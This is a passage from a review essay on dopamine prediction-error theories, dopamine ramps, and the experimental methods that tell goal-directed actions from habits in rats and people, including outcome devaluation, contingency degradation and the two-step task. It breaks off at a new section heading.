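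The paper's reviewers asked Stalnaker's group to discuss a puzzle this creates. A laser activates whichever neurons happen to have the light-sensitive protein, so it must scramble any such pattern, yet laser bursts can make rats learn about particular events. Perhaps the burst controls how much the brain learns at that moment, while other active neurons determine what it learns. Dopamine would then help the brain learn what leads to what without carrying the details itself.

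*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews the studies in rats and humans and concludes that the signal includes information beyond value. Schoenbaum also co-authored the work by Sharpe's and Stalnaker's groups, and Kahnt co-authored the work by Stalnaker's group, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of laboratories.

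### A prediction error with more in it

In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues agree that the original theory is probably too simple. They argue that a suitably generalised prediction error can still explain why dopamine responds to sensory features and movement, but accept that some other findings seem to need a different kind of theory.

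One way to generalise the error is to apply the TD method to things other than reward. The learner keeps a separate prediction for every feature it can detect, such as a tone or the taste of sugar. Let Mⱼ(s) be how often the learner expects to meet feature j from state s onwards, with later occurrences counting for less. Each prediction then has its own error:

δⱼ = fⱼ + γMⱼ(s′) − Mⱼ(s)

where fⱼ is 1 if the feature appears on this step and 0 if it does not. When the feature is reward, this is the ordinary TD error. To get the value of a state, the learner multiplies each prediction by what that feature is currently worth and adds up the results. The set of predictions is known as the successor representation, and it lies between model-free and model-based learning. A learner that predicts sugar as such can respond at once when sugar loses its worth, but it does not work through a chain of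 events one link at a time.

This scheme easily explains identity errors, because a new flavour produces errors in the predictions for both flavours. It also explains how a burst could unblock learning about the clicks, by adding to the error for the tone. The devaluation result is harder to explain. The rats heard the clicks only before sugar entered the experiment, so the learner's prediction of sugar from the clicks is still zero. The clicks have value only because they predict the tone, which has become valuable. Making sugar unwanted does not change the tone's value until the learner encounters the tone again, so the learner should keep responding to the clicks, but the rats did not.

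The generalised-error account can still explain the result if the rats mentally replayed the tone after the sugar had made them ill, and so revised its value. Because replay takes time, the timing of the test could distinguish the two accounts. If the generalised-error account is right, rats tested very soon after the devaluation should still respond to the clicks, and stop only later. If rats instead work through the chain when they hear the clicks, they should respond less from the start. In the 2017 experiment, two days passed between the last injection and the test, which left plenty of time for replay.

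Either way, dopamine would be teaching more than value. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes learning without any reinforcement as impossible to reconcile with TD learning, which is right if the error concerns only reward but too strong if the error can concern a tone. The remaining disagreement is about what sort of knowledge dopamine helps to build. (ANCCR, the theory in which animals look back for causes, also gives dopamine a role in learning how events are related.)

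### Why dopamine rises on the way to a reward

The brain also seems to use knowledge of what leads to what when it computes the error that dopamine signals. After sensory preconditioning, dopamine neurons respond to the first cue even though reward has never followed it, as *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes. Gershman (2017) lists this response among the puzzles for the theory, because the cue has no stored value and the error should therefore be zero. The neurons must be receiving an expectation of reward that the brain has inferred.

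Dopamine ramps raise the same issue. In 2013 researchers reported that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Suppose a rat runs past four markers to a reward worth 1, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. After it learns the track, the markers have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The TD error between the first two is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729, which is zero, as it is at every other step. Value rises along the track while the error stays at zero, so a ramp looks like a signal of value.

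On the other hand, the teleportation experiment by Uchida's group suggests that dopamine signals an error. The error theory could still explain a ramp if the brain's values climb more steeply than discounting requires. If they double at each marker, from 0.125 to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the errors between markers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which is a ramp. But errors cause learning. A positive error at the first marker should raise that marker's value, and learning should continue until the errors disappear.

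Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that the errors persist because the brain has two estimates of value. One is the stored value that TD learning builds up slowly. The other is a value that the animal infers from a model of the world, for instance from what it expects at the goal and how far away the goal is. The inferred value is useful for training the stored one, but it enters only one side of the error:

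δ = r + γ[kV_inferred(s′) + (1 − k)V_stored(s′)] − V_stored(s)

The number k sets the weight of the inferred value. The last term contains only the stored value because the error has to correct that estimate. The bracket contains both values because a learner should move its estimate towards the best information it has.

Suppose the rat on the four-marker track already knows where the reward is, but its stored values are still zero. With k at 0.5, the error is about 0.36 when the rat reaches the second marker, 0.41 at the third and 0.45 at the fourth. As the stored values catch up, the errors shrink to zero. In Priestley and Akam's simulations, stored values became accurate sooner with this rule than with ordinary TD learning. Putting the inferred value on both sides made learning slower than with ordinary TD learning and removed the ramps.

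Two experiments fit the proposal well. Guru and colleagues found that ramps appeared in mice after only a few runs along a new track, faded over long training, and returned when the large and small rewards at the two ends were swapped. Krausz and colleagues recorded from rats in a maze where several routes led to each reward. Finding a reward made the ramp higher on the next visit, even when the rat came by a different route. An ordinary TD learner would have changed only the values of places it had just passed through, whereas an animal that infers value from what is at the goal can revise the value of every route at once.

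### What the reviewers doubted

The journal *eLife* published three reviews with Priestley and Akam's paper, all favourable overall. Two reviewers pointed out that older TD models already explain some of the data, including the teleportation results, so matching those results is not evidence for the new model over the older ones. One wondered whether a TD model with steep enough values could also explain why ramps fade.

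The simulations also depend on convenient settings. The model fixes k at 0.5 throughout, and in most simulations the learning rate for inferred values is at least 50 times the rate for stored ones. With a learning rate of 0.5, one reward moves the expectation at the goal halfway to its new level, so the height of a ramp should depend heavily on the previous trial. One reviewer suggested checking this in existing recordings, and noted that Priestley and Akam lowered the rate to 0.1 for the Krausz experiment without explaining why.

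Another objection concerns the circuit that Campbell and colleagues described, in which D1 neurons first excite dopamine neurons and then inhibit them. If both terms of the subtraction come from the same source, an extra input that only excites would make the error too large, and the stored values would overshoot. This objection may not rule out the proposal, since the inferred value might pass through a similar filter. Priestley and Akam themselves predict that stimulating the path from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons will produce excitation without the later inhibition, so an experiment could settle the question.

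It is also unclear when ramps should occur. They are common when animals move through space but usually absent in simple conditioning. Priestley and Akam suggest that an animal waiting for juice has no landmarks for judging how near the reward is. One reviewer was not persuaded that the model explains the difference, and another asked whether ramps fade, given earlier reports that they persist.

A 2026 preprint, *Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function*, reaches a similar view from a different starting point. It treats time as continuous instead of dividing it into steps, and assumes that a fast model-based process computes changes in value while a slower model-free store keeps a record. These assumptions explain dopamine bursts, slow changes in dopamine between richer and poorer settings, ramps that grow with speed, and ramps that fade with learning.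 The preprint reports that its predictions match two independent sets of rodent recordings, one from freely moving animals and one from animals with their heads held still. Since both theories assume a fast model-based process, their agreement does not show that the brain has one. The Krausz result is better evidence for such a process, because it is hard to explain unless the animals had some knowledge of the maze.

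### How much of the model-free picture survives

The strongest evidence that the dopamine signal is not purely model-free concerns its inputs. Dopamine neurons respond to cues whose importance an animal can only have inferred, and dopamine ramps change along routes the animal has not just taken. But a signal can draw on a model of the world without teaching the animal that model. In Priestley and Akam's proposal, dopamine teaches only how good each place is, and the knowledge of the maze comes from elsewhere.

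The preconditioning experiments bear more directly on goals. In them, a dopamine burst helped rats learn which event follows which, and the rats later used that knowledge in a way that depended on whether they wanted sugar. Evidence from people is less direct. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment in which volunteers who took L-DOPA, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, relied more on model-based choice than volunteers who took a placebo. But the drug acts for far longer than a burst, and it may have made people more willing to work out consequences without helping them learn any.

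Dopamine therefore seems likely to contribute to both kinds of learning, although the evidence for its role in learning value is broader and comes from more laboratories. These results also do not demonstrate goal-directed action, because the rats learned that clicks lead to a tone but did nothing to produce either sound. To press a lever for the sake of food, an animal must know that its own action brings the food, not just that one event follows another.

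## How do experiments tell a goal-directed action from a habit?

Researchers can find out whether a rat presses a lever for food or out of habit by making the food unwanted. Most research on animal habits relies on this procedure, called outcome devaluation.

### Spoiling the food

In the standard version, from 1981, Adams and Dickinson (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for and others ill after eating the free food. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to avoid the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food.

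The experiment included free food as a control, because nausea might make any rat sluggish or put it off eating in general. Both groups had a familiar food paired with illness. They differed only in whether they had earned that food by pressing the lever, so the rats that pressed less must have learned something about that food in particular. The lever was out of reach during the illness because nausea felt while pressing could punish the pressing itself, as in Thorndike's law of effect. The rats might then press less whether or not they had a goal.

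Withholding food during the test prevents the same problem. If each press brought a pellet that the rat now found disgusting, the pellets would gradually punish the pressing, and even a rat pressing purely from habit would slow down. An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* compared tests with and without food. Rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals, and some of them then learned to avoid the sucrose pellets they had been earning. When no pellets came, these rats pressed the correct lever as much as rats that still liked the pellets. When pressing brought pellets again, they pressed less than the others. An experimenter who ran only the second test might have concluded that the rats had been pressing to get the pellets.

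The experimenter also has to check that the rat no longer wants the food in the place where it will be tested. A rat that had learned to avoid pellets only in another room might keep pressing the lever in the test chamber and appear to be acting from habit. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) describes a procedure that guards against this. The rats went through five two-day cycles. On one day of each cycle, a rat ate one food for 15 minutes and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day, it ate a second food and had a harmless injection of salt water, so that both foods came with the same handling. The first cycle took place in a separate room and the other four in the test chamber, with the levers withdrawn.

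Another check is to count visits to the food tray. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats that no longer wanted the food pressed the lever as much as rats that still did, but they visited the tray less often. Their pressing did not fall even though they evidently knew during the test that the food was no longer worth collecting.

### Does the rat believe that pressing brings the food?

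A rat might press less after devaluation even if its pressing was not goal-directed. The lever may attract the rat because it reminds the rat of food, much as the smell of a bakery attracts people who have no plan to buy bread. If the food becomes disgusting, the lever loses its attraction and the rat presses less, even though it never believed that pressing made the food arrive.

Contingency degradation tests that belief. Suppose the rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses the lever, and no chance in any other second. The experimenter then raises the chance to 5% in the other seconds too. The rat still likes pellets, sees the lever and gets food in the same box, but pressing no longer affects its chance of getting a pellet. As Dolan and Dayan explain, a rat whose pressing is goal-directed should press less.

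A rat given free pellets might also press less because it is busy eating. Experimenters can test for this by training two actions for two foods, such as pressing a lever for sucrose and pulling a chain for grain, and then giving only the sucrose for free. A rat that was just busy eating would do less of both. If it mainly stops pressing the lever, it must know which action brings which food.

In the degradation test, the rat experiences the new arrangement for some time, so even a learner that stored only how much food each action had brought could come to press less, as it found that waiting brought just as much. A devaluation test avoids this problem because it is run without food, which leaves such a learner nothing to learn from. But degradation leaves the lever as closely associated with food as before, so it can rule out the possibility that the rat presses merely because the lever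 attracts it. Each test rules out an explanation that the other leaves open, so an action that passes both is very likely to be goal-directed.

### When rats stop responding to devaluation

In 1982, Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing even though they had learned to avoid the food. The extra training had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

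How the experimenter pays the rat also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has some chance of bringing food, say 1 in 15. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable delay, say 30 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. A rat that presses regularly, 30 times a minute, would earn about the same on both schedules. If it doubles its effort, the results are very different:

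| Schedule | Pellets per hour at 30 presses a minute | Pellets per hour at 60 presses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio (1 press in 15) | 120 | 240 |
| Interval (30 seconds on average) | about 116 | about 118 |

Habits form more readily on the interval schedule, where extra pressing brings almost no extra reward. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported in 1983 that devaluation reduced pressing more after ratio training than after interval training.

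Not every experiment clearly separates goal-directed actions from habits. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats pressed for sugar water containing alcohol. After interval training, 17 rats that had learned to avoid the drink pressed about as much as 13 that had not. After ratio training, 16 rats that had learned to avoid it pressed less than 13 that had not, a gap that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. A direct comparison of the two schedules did not reach statistical significance (p = 0.16), so the experiment doesn't establish that the schedule made the difference. Rats that worked for plain sugar water on the interval schedule also pressed less after learning to avoid it, which suggests that interval training may encourage habits but doesn't always produce them.

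Dickinson has proposed an explanation for why interval schedules and long training both lead to habits. A rat may keep believing that pressing brings food only if it experiences what happens when it presses less. On an interval schedule, it gets almost as much food when it presses less. After long training, it presses at a high, steady rate and rarely finds out what happens when it stops. On this account, the belief fades in both cases and pressing becomes a habit.

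An experiment by Klossek and colleagues (2011) with preschool children supports this. The children learned two actions that each brought a different video clip. One group always had both actions available, while the other had only one at a time. The children then watched one of the clips until they tired of it. Afterward, those who had trained with a choice preferred the action that brought the other clip, while those who had trained on one action at a time chose both equally. Repetition alone cannot explain this difference, because both groups had performed each action equally often during training.

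### Which parts of the brain matter

Brain damage can make rats' actions more goal-directed or more habitual, depending on where the damage is. Much of this research concerns the dorsal (upper) striatum, which has an inner (dorsomedial) and an outer (dorsolateral) region.

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002), in *From habits to actions*, trained rats to press a lever on interval schedules until those with intact brains pressed at similar rates whether or not the outcome had become aversive. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum did not develop this habit. The same researchers' 2004 paper, *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, describes the effect more fully. After learning to avoid the sucrose they had worked for, the damaged rats pressed less, even though no sucrose came during the test. They could still learn to press, and they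 still expected pressing to produce sucrose.

Damage to the dorsomedial striatum has the opposite effect. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats with this damage act from habit after an amount of training that leaves intact rats goal-directed. They describe a similar contrast in the frontal cortex. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area fail both the devaluation test and the contingency test, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The prelimbic area seems to matter mainly for learning goal-directed control, because damage after training does not remove it.

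The review *Investigating habits* reports that rats become more sensitive to outcomes when researchers briefly suppress the infralimbic cortex with drugs or light. Suppressing a brain area for the length of a test could not restore knowledge that long training had erased, so these rats must have still known what the lever brings without using that knowledge. This counts against Dickinson's explanation, at least as a full account of habits.

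These results do not neatly separate the brain into regions for habits and regions for goal-directed actions. An animal may persist in an action out of habit, or because it has planned ahead and expects persistence to bring a reward. Crego, Amaya and colleagues (2024), in *A role for the dorsolateral striatum in prospective action control*, tried to distinguish these explanations by inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum when the number of presses needed for a reward changed from one to three. As the paper's title indicates, they think the region also contributes to forward-looking control. Dolan and Dayan add that researchers have not agreed on which part of the primate brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex.

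### Rats without dopamine in the outer striatum

If habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum, they might also depend on the dopamine that reaches it. *Investigating habits* cites a 2005 experiment by Faure and colleagues as evidence that they do. The experimenters gave 12 rats a toxin that destroyed much of the dopamine supply to the outer striatum, and gave 12 others a sham operation. Sixteen weeks later, the rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet and pull a chain for another, with a light or a tone to signal when each action would earn a pellet. The rats given the toxin took about twice as long to reach the required standard, 12 sessions rather than 6. After 22 more sessions, the two groups performed about equally well.

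Before the test, each rat could eat as much as it liked of one kind of pellet for an hour. When the control rats had filled up on the pellet they earned by pressing the lever, they showed no clear drop in pressing, so lever pressing had apparently become a habit. They did pull the chain less after filling up on the pellet they earned by pulling it. The dopamine-depleted rats cut back on whichever action earned the pellet they were full of, so both of their actions had stayed goal-directed despite the long training.

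The control rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain at the same rate and over the same number of sessions, but only lever pressing became a habit. The experimenters suggest that pulling a chain takes more effort and so needs more practice to become habitual. The same rat can be habitual with a lever and goal-directed with a chain, so it would be misleading to describe the whole animal as either.

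Each of these comparisons involved only six rats, so the failure to find an effect is weak evidence of a habit. In a later test, in which the actions did bring pellets, the experimenters compared the two groups directly on the lever, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Other work makes the finding more credible. *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* reports that rats no longer formed habits normally when inflammation destroyed the dopamine supply to the same region. A drug that protected the dopamine neurons restored habit learning. That experiment had 16 healthy rats, 21 with inflammation, and 17 with inflammation and the drug.

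Together, these findings suggest that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum helps habits form or run, and that goal-directed action can occur without dopamine there. Removing dopamine from this region left rats more responsive to the expected outcomes of their actions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that dopamine reinforcement gives animals goals.

Dopamine may still play a part in goal-directed action. The toxin spared the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, where researchers have recorded many of the error-like signals, so the rats may have used dopamine there to learn what each action brought. The toxin also removed both the slow background level of dopamine and its bursts and dips, and the loss lasted through training and testing. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a prediction error teaches habits or whether rats merely need some dopamine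 in the depleted region to perform them. *Investigating habits* mentions more specific evidence for a role in learning. Animals did not form habits normally after researchers removed from their dopamine neurons a receptor that helps those neurons fire in bursts.

Willuhn and colleagues tracked dopamine release in rats over the course of training and found that the signals neither stopped nor shifted between regions of the striatum, according to Neuroscience News' *A Yet Unknown Neural Mechanism of Habit Formation Identified*. If control of behaviour does pass from the inner to the outer striatum as a habit develops, a change in where dopamine is released doesn't seem to be the cause.

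### Why habits are hard to create in people

An early experiment by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that habits are easy to produce in the laboratory. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks, with 16 people training for one day and 15 for three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

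de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce habits by extra training, all of which failed. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant electric shock to the wrist. A white shape on the left of a screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless they pressed the left pedal within three quarters of a second, and the right side worked the same way. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine in full view of the participant. A person acting from habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist.

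In the first experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by an average of 74%, against 2% for the other wrist, and longer training did not significantly change the pattern. In the second, 72 people avoided a loud noise after 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal. The result was similar, and the group with the most practice was, if anything, more flexible than the group with 48 trials. A third experiment tried to make slips more likely by putting people under time pressure. Forty-three participants earned coins by responding to pictures, some of which they had practised 160 times and others 32 times. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash that gave some of the coins a negative value, and showed the pictures in quick succession. The extra practice again had no detectable effect. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure and did not reproduce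 her result.

These groups were mostly larger than Tricomi's, so bad luck is not a very good explanation for five failures in a row. One possibility is that the training was too short. Even 160 repetitions of a response is far less practice than people get at tying a shoelace. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes earlier work that fits this idea. Psychologists taught people to make "if this happens, I will do that" plans. The plans disrupted a response that the participants had practised in a laboratory for five days, but did not break their smoking habits. The paper therefore used associations from everyday life, such as going on green and stopping on red.

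*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a more recent method, in which people trained outside the laboratory by playing a mobile phone game whenever they liked. With longer training, they became less sensitive to devaluation, as rats do. However, the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had trained more and collected more rewards. If each reward simply strengthened a habit a little, these players should have had the strongest habits. Perhaps they were paying more attention to the results of their actions.

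The contingency test has not solved the problem either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, examined a strict version in which a response that used to earn a reward now prevents it. A person with a strong habit should keep responding and lose rewards, but the test did not detect habits. The participants may not have formed habits, or the test may have missed them.

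### What a failed test means

An animal that keeps working for an unwanted outcome may have a strong habit, or it may understand too little about what its action brings to override even a weak one. For example, a rat with a damaged dorsomedial striatum and an intact rat that has made 500 rewarded presses both keep pressing after the reward is devalued, although the first may never have had much goal-directed control.

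This matters for research on obsessive–compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking. In an earlier version of the shock experiment, patients did as well as other people after three trials with each signal. After 30 more they did worse, because they kept trying to avoid a shock that could no longer happen. They seemed to form habits unusually fast. But de Wit and colleagues found that extra training made no reliable difference to healthy people on tasks of this kind, which suggests that the tasks are better at measuring goal-directed control than the strength of habits. The researchers therefore lean towards thinking that the patients' goal-directed control was impaired.

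An animal may also fail a devaluation test because it does not know that the outcome has lost its value, even if it knows exactly what the lever brings. Rats that are no longer hungry, for example, often keep pressing for pellets until they have tried the pellets when not hungry. Checking whether the animal still eats the food helps rule out some of these cases, but not all, because the animal may learn of the change by tasting the food during the check.

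Passing the test is easier to interpret than failing it. If a rat that no longer wants sucrose immediately presses less on the lever that used to bring it, but keeps pulling the chain that brings grain, it must be using something it has learned about sucrose in particular. The rat may also have a habit of pressing that this knowledge overrides. Dolan and Dayan think goal-directed and habitual control probably develop side by side and compete. If so, a test result shows only which one prevailed at the time.

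## Is goal-directed control the same as model-based learning?

Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, treats goal-directed control as model-based learning and habit as model-free learning. It proposes that the brain runs both and acts on whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time.

The theory gave a mathematical form to psychology's old distinction between goal-directed and habitual action. Many researchers now use "goal-directed" interchangeably with "model-based", and "habitual" with "model-free", but the definitions differ. Whether an action is goal-directed depends on what the animal knows and wants, whereas "model-based" describes a way of computing a choice. An animal might therefore act for a goal without computing its choice that way.

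### One lever, two kinds of value

Daw, Niv and Dayan treat the usual lever experiment as a small tree of situations. A rat can start by pressing the lever or by going to the food tray. If it presses the lever, food worth 1 drops into the tray, and the rat can then collect it. If it goes to the tray first, it gets nothing.

A model-free rat stores a number for each action, and after enough training the number for pressing is 1. (The theory ignores discounting here.) A model-based rat stores the tree and calculates the value of pressing when it has to choose:

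value of pressing = chance that pressing leads to food × what the food is now worth

Pressing always works in this example, so the chance is 1. Then the experimenter makes the food disgusting, and its worth falls to 0.

| Value of pressing | Before devaluation | After devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free (stored) | 1 | 1 |
| Model-based (calculated) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

Both rats may know that the food is now bad, because both have eaten it and felt ill. But the model-free rat updates its number for pressing only from what happens after it presses. No food comes during the test, so the number falls with each press. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops from 1 to 0.9 after one press and to 0.81 after two. It falls just as fast in a model-free rat that still likes the food, so devaluation doesn't change how much model-free rats press.

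### When the stored value takes over

In the theory, each system estimates value and also produces a variance, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suppose the model-based estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, and the stored value is 0.9 with a variance of 0.03. The animal uses the model-based estimate because it is more reliable, even though the stored value is higher.

Early in training, the model-based system's estimates are more certain. One new experience immediately affects every value calculated from the model, whereas TD learning carries its effect back one step at a time. With practice, the values stored by TD learning become reliable too, but the model-based estimates keep some error that practice can't remove, because the theory assumes that each step in calculating consequences adds noise. Control therefore passes to the stored values, which would explain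 why Adams's rats stopped responding to devaluation after 500 rewarded presses.

The theory also predicts exceptions. Going to the tray is only one step from food, so working out its value adds little noise, and it should stay goal-directed for longer than pressing. Some rats do keep pressing for food they no longer want while visiting the tray less. Daw, Niv and Dayan admit that this evidence was less persuasive than the rest, since the effect in their main example was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups. Rats that learn two actions for two foods should be another exception. They get less experience of each action, so their stored values stay uncertain and the model should stay in control. Such rats often do remain sensitive to devaluation, but in Faure and colleagues' experiment, healthy rats with both a lever and a chain still seemed to form a habit of pressing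 the lever.

Most of these results were already known when the theory appeared, so matching them supports it less than a successful prediction would. The theory makes a riskier prediction about the rats that keep pressing when full until they have tasted the pellets in that state. The standard explanation is that they need to taste the pellets to learn that they are now worth less. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the model-based system already assigns the pellets a lower value, and that tasting them makes this estimate more certain, which lets the system take over from habit. If so, rats without a working habit system should press less even if they have never tasted the pellets when full.

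In this theory, habits are reasonable because both systems aim at the same rewards, and the stored value controls behavior when it is likely to guide choices better.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test changes an outcome's value once and then looks for an effect on behavior. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the value of places changes continually, so every trial is a small test.

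Seventeen people did the task in a brain scanner, for 201 trials each. Each trial began with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A led to place X 70% of the time and to place Y the other 30%, and option B did the reverse. At X or Y, the person chose again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. The participants knew that the odds of reaching each place would stay fixed, but had to learn which option usually led where.

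Suppose someone chooses A, arrives at Y by the rare path, and wins. A model-free learner strengthens A, because choosing A ended in a reward. A model-based learner raises its estimate of Y and then works out how best to get back there. If it now values Y at 1 and X at 0, it computes:

A = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

B = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

It switches to B, although A has just led to a reward. Real learners would change their estimates less. If both places started at 0.5 and the reward raised Y to 0.75, A would be worth 0.575 and B 0.675, so B would still be the better choice.

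| What followed the choice of A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common path, win | Repeats A more | Repeats A more |
| Common path, no win | Repeats A less | Repeats A less |
| Rare path, win | Repeats A more | Repeats A less |
| Rare path, no win | Repeats A less | Repeats A more |

On average, a win made participants more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect depended on which path they had taken, as model-based learning predicts. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed a clear effect of winning and 10 showed a clear influence of the path.

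Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixes the two values:

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The median w was 0.39, so model-free values had somewhat more influence than model-based ones. If the model-free values in the example are 1 for A and 0 for B, the mixture gives A about 0.73 and B about 0.27. This person would probably stay with A, but would be less likely to do so than a purely model-free learner.

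The brain scans gave a more surprising result. A mixture of model-free and model-based prediction errors fitted the signal in the ventral (lower) striatum better than model-free errors alone, and the signal was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. Many researchers had thought that this signal came from a separate model-free system that learns from dopamine. In that case, it would not depend on the odds of reaching X or Y, even in people who take the odds into account. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which reflect neural activity indirectly.

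Blood oxygen in the striatum reflects several kinds of input, so the model-based part of the scan signal may not come from dopamine. A separate analysis of activity at the start of each trial found an effect of the previous reward but no reliable model-based effect on average. The model-based effect was again larger, though, in people who planned more.

Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner might train habits. The brain could use its model to compute prediction errors, which would then strengthen actions. Priestley and Akam explain dopamine ramps in a similar way, with knowledge of the world training stored values. On either account, the brain could store the results of planning and use them later without planning again.

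### Simple rules that imitate planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a learner can switch to B after a rare win without looking ahead, even though the switch looks like planning. It only has to choose A after a win at X or a loss at Y, and B after a win at Y or a loss at X. A learner can acquire these rules through ordinary model-free learning if it treats the result of the last trial as part of its current situation. The dispute over dopamine also involved the difficulty of knowing which situations an animal distinguishes.

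Akam and colleagues also simulated a subtler learner. It used many past trials to infer which place was currently more rewarding, and had a fixed response for each possibility. Its choices looked much like a planner's, and it earned rewards about as often.

The task's design makes this problem hard to avoid. In simulations of the original version, a planner and a simple model-free learner each won about 56% of the time, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning brings no advantage in that version. People may plan anyway because they have been told how the task works, but an animal has little reason to. Researchers who study animals therefore want a more predictable version. In one that Akam and colleagues simulated, the common path occurred 80% of the time and the better place gave a reward 80% of the time. The planner won 65% of trials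 and the simple learner won 59%. But more predictable rewards also make the place of the last win a better guide to the next choice, so rules that imitate planning become more effective.

Counting only repeated choices in the simplified task can also mislead researchers. In the simulations, even the simple model-free learner seemed to take the path into account. The options it strongly favoured were usually the better ones, which lead more often to common wins and rare losses. It was therefore especially likely to repeat its choice after those results, but only because it already strongly favoured that option. Controlling for whether each choice was the better one removed the false effect. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that small design changes can make a purely model-free learner look model-based.

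This criticism applies less strongly to the original human experiment. There, a win at one place only weakly predicts which next choice is better, so the choices the simple rules produce only weakly resemble planning. Akam and colleagues found that they could distinguish all their simulated learners by fitting full models to the choices, and they accept that the evidence is strong for model-based choice in people who know how the task works.

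One response has been to redesign the task for animals. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the usual paths sometimes reverse, so that A starts leading mostly to Y. A fixed rule such as "after a win at Y, choose B" then gives the wrong answer, while a learner that keeps track of the paths can adjust. The paper also mentions that a distracting second task normally disrupts model-based choice in people, but no longer does after long training. This is a reason for caution about people, who may with enough practice develop automatic responses that closely resemble planning.

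### Planning with the wrong map

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take a person who plans for a model-free learner. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) reports that more detailed instructions led people to make mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence.

The researchers found this by accident. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their informal account of the work, explains that they had set out to study habits but got results that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story. In one version, participants were musicians who travelled by magic carpet to one of two mountains, where genies might pay them for a song. The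 researchers expected the story to reduce confusion, but did not expect the signs of model-free learning to disappear.

This could happen if someone wrongly believes that the paths keep changing. Suppose they choose A, reach Y by the rare path and win, and conclude that A now leads to Y 80% of the time. If they value Y at 1 and X at 0, they compute A as 0.8 and B as 0.7, so they choose A again. An observer would count this as model-free behaviour, although the person has worked out the consequences of both options. Akam and colleagues had simulated a planner that relied heavily on the latest path it had taken. Winning and whether the path was common or rare each separately had a strong effect on its next choice. The combination of the two, which is the usual sign of planning, had a weaker effect.

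Researchers in Madrid replied by repeating the magic carpet experiment. They gave the same story to 59 people, compared with 24 in the original, and found a mixture of model-based and model-free choice. Leaving out everyone who failed a question about the instructions made no meaningful difference. For a further group, the options stayed in the same positions on the screen, so each could become linked to a particular movement. Winning had a somewhat larger effect on whether people in this group repeated a choice, as one would expect if some of the model-free pattern comes from learned responses.

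Misunderstanding of the task probably explains some apparently model-free behaviour but, given the Madrid results, is unlikely to explain all of it. An intermediate score can't show whether people misunderstood the task. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with alcohol use disorder had an average model-based weight of 0.63, which could mean that they were combining two kinds of learning or that some of them were planning with an incorrect model of the task.

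### More than two processes

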